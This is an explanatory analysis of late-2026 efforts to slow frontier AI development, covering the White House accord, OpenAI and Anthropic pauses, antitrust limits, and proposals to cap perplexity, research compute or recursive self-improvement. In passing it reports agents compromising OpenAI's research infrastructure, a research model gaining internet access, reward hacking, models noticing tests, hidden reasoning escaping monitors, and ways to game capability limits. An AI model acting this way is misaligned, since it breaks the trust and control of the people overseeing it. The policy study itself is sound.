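On September 29, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent auditor assess it, and have an independent committee of its board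 oversee the whole process. None of these layers restricts the pace of development or the amount of compute a company uses for training.

The accord goes some way towards the independent audits that Altman called for in 2023. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it leaves open the possibility of later laws. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as having achieved its goal.

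### What OpenAI and Anthropic delayed

OpenAI had already paused some of its training. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, while some other research continued.

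A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI has also introduced internal reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These reviews fall short of the one Altman suggested in 2023 because OpenAI conducts them itself, after the model already exists. The pause did not delay the company's products, and on September 29 it presented a range of more autonomous ones, including a personal assistant.

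Anthropic delayed pretraining from November until at least January 2027. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors. OpenAI's pauses responded to its own security failures. By contrast, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles he wanted written into law, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

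A two-month delay does not slow the growth of compute by much. Suppose a company's next large run would have come a year after its last and used five times as much compute, in line with the recent trend. If the same run comes after 14 months, compute grows about 4-fold a year instead of 5-fold, which is still above Nardo's 2023 limit of 1.58-fold. The small slowdown disappears if the company uses the extra time to gather chips for a bigger run.

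The 14-day wait could matter more if development speeds up. It adds about 8% to a six-month development cycle but nearly 50% to a one-month cycle, provided the company cannot use the two weeks for other work on the successor.

Each of these steps was one company's decision. Rivals had no duty to match it, and the company could end it whenever it chose.

### Where OpenAI's restricted chips went

On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model, released in September as GPT-6 Astra, might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks. OpenAI therefore required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. In the following week, according to figures OpenAI published, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% after the drop in July. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

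It may seem odd that a rise of 17.2% could nearly cancel a fall of 59.2%, but the other models had far more chips to begin with. For the rise to equal 85% of the fall, they must have had about 2.9 times as many (0.85 × 0.592 ÷ 0.172). So Astra-class models started with roughly a quarter of the total. For every 100 chips in use before the restriction, the figures work out as follows:

| Chips allocated to | Before August 7 | A week later |
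|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

For every 100 chips, Astra-class work lost about 15 and other models gained about 13, so the total fell by only about 2%. The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving their work to other models, and that some researchers reported finding other uses for the chips.

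The restriction may still have served its purpose, which was to keep a possibly dangerous model in secure environments, since the remaining Astra work had to take place there. But a rule meant to slow AI development as a whole would achieve little if it worked the same way. Chips are expensive and can do many kinds of work, so a company that cannot use them for one model has a strong reason to use them for another. The Next Web observes that OpenAI's figures come from a company that wanted its restriction to work. A company that resented an outside limit would probably look harder for ways around it.

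On a broad reading, the limit Altman described in 2023 would have covered much of this displaced work. But by 2026 it was harder to tell which compute goes into creating new models. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. Running these agents is not training, but it helps create the next model. If a limit covered training but not the agents, companies could move compute into automated research, the activity that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* most wanted to be able to slow.

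### The legal obstacle to an agreement

Altman imagined in 2023 that the most advanced efforts would agree among themselves to limit the growth of training compute. In the United States, antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a pact to slow the development of new models could look like such an agreement. A private pact is therefore legally risky, though a company may slow down on its own or a law may require all of them to. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, listed antitrust among the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown.

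Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman responded that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer had taken a similar position on September 9. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that OpenAI would work with other developers on safety standards "with or without government support". The two positions are partly compatible, because companies can probably share methods for monitoring their models at little legal risk, but a joint limit on how fast they improve those models is much harder to defend legally.

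On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The companies had not announced a joint limit, so the subscribers are relying on public statements as evidence of one. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to be wary of anything more definite than public support.

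In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which safety talks are acceptable, but it would protect companies less than an exemption if they agreed to limit their pace, since private parties could still sue.

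Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objects that companies should not set their own pace at all. Some people in the industry agree, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who also signed the July statement and wants democratic processes, not individual developers, to decide the pace of progress. An antitrust waiver would not meet this objection, because the companies would still choose the limit, even if they chose it together. The objection is weaker as a case against the pauses of 2026, since no public body was ready to set a pace instead. Trump told reporters at the signing of the accord that AI firms should police themselves.

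## November and December 2026: competing proposals for what to limit

Even with an antitrust waiver, the companies would have to agree on what to limit, and four proposals from late 2026 differed on this. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted to limit how well models predict text, and Altman backed him. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wanted to limit the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Amodei wanted a law requiring developers to wait before using a new model to help build its successors. In Congress, a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit the growth of capabilities directly.

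| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | A likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limits | How well a pretrained model predicts text | Not specified | Put more effort into later training, or make the score look worse |
| Larsen and Dean's cap | The share of compute spent on capabilities research | Auditors | Label capabilities research as something else |
| Amodei's waiting period | The use of a new model to build its successors | A government agency, and evaluators inside the companies | Make many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable |
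| SAFE AI Act draft | The growth of capabilities | A regulator in the Commerce Department, and evaluators inside the companies | Hide some of a model's abilities during tests |

### Pachocki's limit on perplexity

On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. Perplexity measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki believes most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from pretraining.

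A model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first correct token. A model that assigns every correct token a probability of one half scores −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A score of 0.90, roughly that of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%.

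Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reached roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what they would be. He also expected such models to be harder to monitor and more likely to notice when someone was testing them. He proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. Pachocki did not commit to a number for the first limit.

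The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Altman calling the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". Altman hoped the field could agree to common limits and thought doing so would be "very wise". In 2023 he had written only that an agreement might be important at some point.

OpenAI's models may reach Pachocki's range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's published data on 13 models. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 0.761. At the faster rate, a released model would reach 0.70 in about five months, around April 2027, while at the older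 rate it would take nearly three years. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732.

The faster rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, progress could slow again when that backlog runs out. But Anthropic's progress sped up too. A Chinese article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the losses that Anthropic published on December 4. They fell by 0.034 in the 23 months to February 2025, and by 0.025 in the seven months between April and November 2026, counting an unreleased model. That is more than twice the earlier rate, though the speedup is much smaller than OpenAI's.

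### Objections to a perplexity limit

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki himself conceded. Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, do not correspond to particular dangerous abilities that a developer could test for, and miss progress made outside pretraining. Also, nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

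Log-perplexity is hard to compare between companies partly because their models differ in tokenisation, the way a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 84. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens, its log-perplexity is 84 ÷ 120 = 0.70. If the other splits it into 140 tokens, its log-perplexity is 84 ÷ 140 = 0.60. The second model looks better only because it splits the text into smaller pieces. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit per token would stop Anthropic first.

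This problem is fairly easy to solve. Developers could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared set of test texts. Without shared texts, comparing the published losses is useless. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index are close, at 179.4 and 176.4.

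Progress outside pretraining is a more serious problem. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used OpenAI's own models to illustrate it in his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
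| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

A perplexity limit could still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 publicly downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He estimated that their capability scores rose 6.9 points a year when perplexity stayed the same, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models overall. So about half of the progress (plausibly 35% to 75%) would continue under a limit. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to the leading companies. If they could no longer improve pretraining, they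 would probably work harder on everything else, so the limit would slow them by less than half.

Kaplan warned that this extra effort would itself be dangerous, because companies would apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers want. As evidence that better pretraining helps, Anthropic compared four models given the same later training. According to 机器之心, a measure of misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 in the smallest model to 2.67 in the largest.

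That evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one company. Kaplan also acknowledged that the largest was the most likely to detect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the test. OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that better pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepted that this happens, but argued that the models that monitor them would improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

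Companies could also make their scores worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but Kaplan mentions subtler ones, such as changing the last phase of pretraining or the goal the model is trained on. Customers do not pay for low perplexity, so a company loses almost nothing by scoring poorly. Making a model do badly on general tests of capability hurts the company more, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie.

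Under a limit, companies could keep looking for better training methods and save them for later. If the limit ended or a company broke it, progress could jump. This is another version of the overhang problem, with unused methods instead of unused chips. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They argue that a temporary slowdown is useful unless the harm from the later jump outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and that companies could amend a flawed standard after adopting it. They would also limit research into better pretraining methods.

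### Larsen and Dean's limit on research compute

Larsen has also proposed a different limit with Romeo Dean. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute among different uses, and auditors would check the figures. Companies would be allowed to use at most 15% of their compute for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable. They could use the rest to serve customers or work on safety. A company that moved its chips from one restricted model to another, as OpenAI's researchers apparently did in August, would gain nothing, because the cap would cover research on both.

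Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay AI progress by about a year. Rough arithmetic, separate from their modelling, gives a similar figure. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025. If all of that counted as capabilities research, the cap would cut that share from 50% to 15%. OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling each year. If its compute grew at the same rate, it would regain the lost research compute in about 13 months. If only four-fifths of the research counted as capabilities research, it would take about 11 months.

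One weakness of the cap is that it sets progress back once but does not lower the growth rate afterwards, unless governments tighten it or also limit total compute. After the initial cut, a company's capabilities research could grow as fast as its total compute, which would still be tripling each year. The estimate also assumes that progress depends only on research compute. A company that used its smaller share more carefully would lose less than a year.

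Auditors would have a difficult job because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and a company has a strong incentive to describe it as safety research. Small errors would matter because the cap is low. If a company disguised 5% of its compute as safety research, its real share for capabilities research would rise from 15% to 20%, a third more than the rule allows. The cap could also create an overhang, since a company could quickly move its compute back to capabilities research if the rule ended.

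### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, in the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Three of the principles concern risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and the fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

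Amodei proposed a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" during which developers could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period substantially. He wanted to distinguish the ordinary use of AI tools in research from a future in which models build their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic has already begun a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment.

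Unlike a perplexity limit, a wait limits how many generations can follow one another in a year. If a company must wait 60 days before using each new generation to help build the next, the maximum is six. With a 90-day wait, it is four. But the rule does not limit how much each generation can improve on the last, or how much compute a company can use to build it.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would be fairly short. The project's model generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. Under these assumptions, a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very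 wide ranges. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait.

The rule would probably apply less widely in practice than Lifland's model assumes. Amodei's proposal covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of small improvements and argue that none was significant. It could also keep using older models for research during the wait. Evaluators inside the company could at least see which models its researchers were using, which would be hard for an outsider.

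Amodei's fifth principle, pacing the frontier, goes further than the waiting period. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises it as a law that would set capability thresholds and block the training or use of models that crossed them without matching gains in safety and security. The speed of development would then depend on how quickly safety improved, much as in Pachocki's plan, but under a law instead of an agreement among companies.

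Such a law needs a way to measure capability. On November 30, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to perplexity but had not named a specific test. Kaplan replied four days later. According to 机器之心, he wanted to keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add an overall capability score for the finished model. He would also test whether models can escape monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Combining these measures would be harder to cheat than a single number, but regulators would have to make more judgements. Lifland doubts that anyone can yet make those judgements well, so he prefers a cap on research compute.

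### The SAFE AI Act draft

The SAFE AI Act would let the US government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The Act would leave stronger state laws in force, which Amodei also wants. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

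This proposal is the closest of the four to the yearly limit on capability growth that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in May 2023. A legal requirement would also avoid the antitrust problem. But the regulator would still need a way to measure capability, and a company that wanted to move faster could try to hide what its models can do. Giving government evaluators access to unreleased models would make hiding this harder.

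The act is a long way from becoming law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft, a text that lawmakers circulate for comment, with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have begun until about June 2028. On METR's faster trend, OpenAI's released models would have reached 0.70 more than a year before that.

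### Which proposal is closest to Altman's forecast

Of the four proposals, Larsen and Dean's cap is closest to Altman's wording in February 2023, when he wrote of limiting the growth of "compute used for creating new models". It is the only one that limits such compute, and it would cover the experiments behind a new model as well as the final training run. But it would limit a share of compute, whereas Altman wrote of limiting a growth rate. Pachocki's plan, which Altman supports, is closer to the forecast in another respect, because it relies on an agreement among the leading developers. But it would limit the result of pretraining, regardless of how much compute was used.

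The main reason to prefer another measure is that training runs have become much more efficient. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. Some of these were the most capable models available at the time, so even leading models fell below the thresholds in California and New York. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Since June, Anthropic has been asking lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

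A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz made a similar argument for limiting perplexity. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, and a limit on perplexity would cover those gains, at least in pretraining. Lorica would give at least as much attention to how much of the model-building work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

These arguments are mainly against limiting the compute used in a single training run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, so a limit on all research compute would slow even a company whose final training runs were small.
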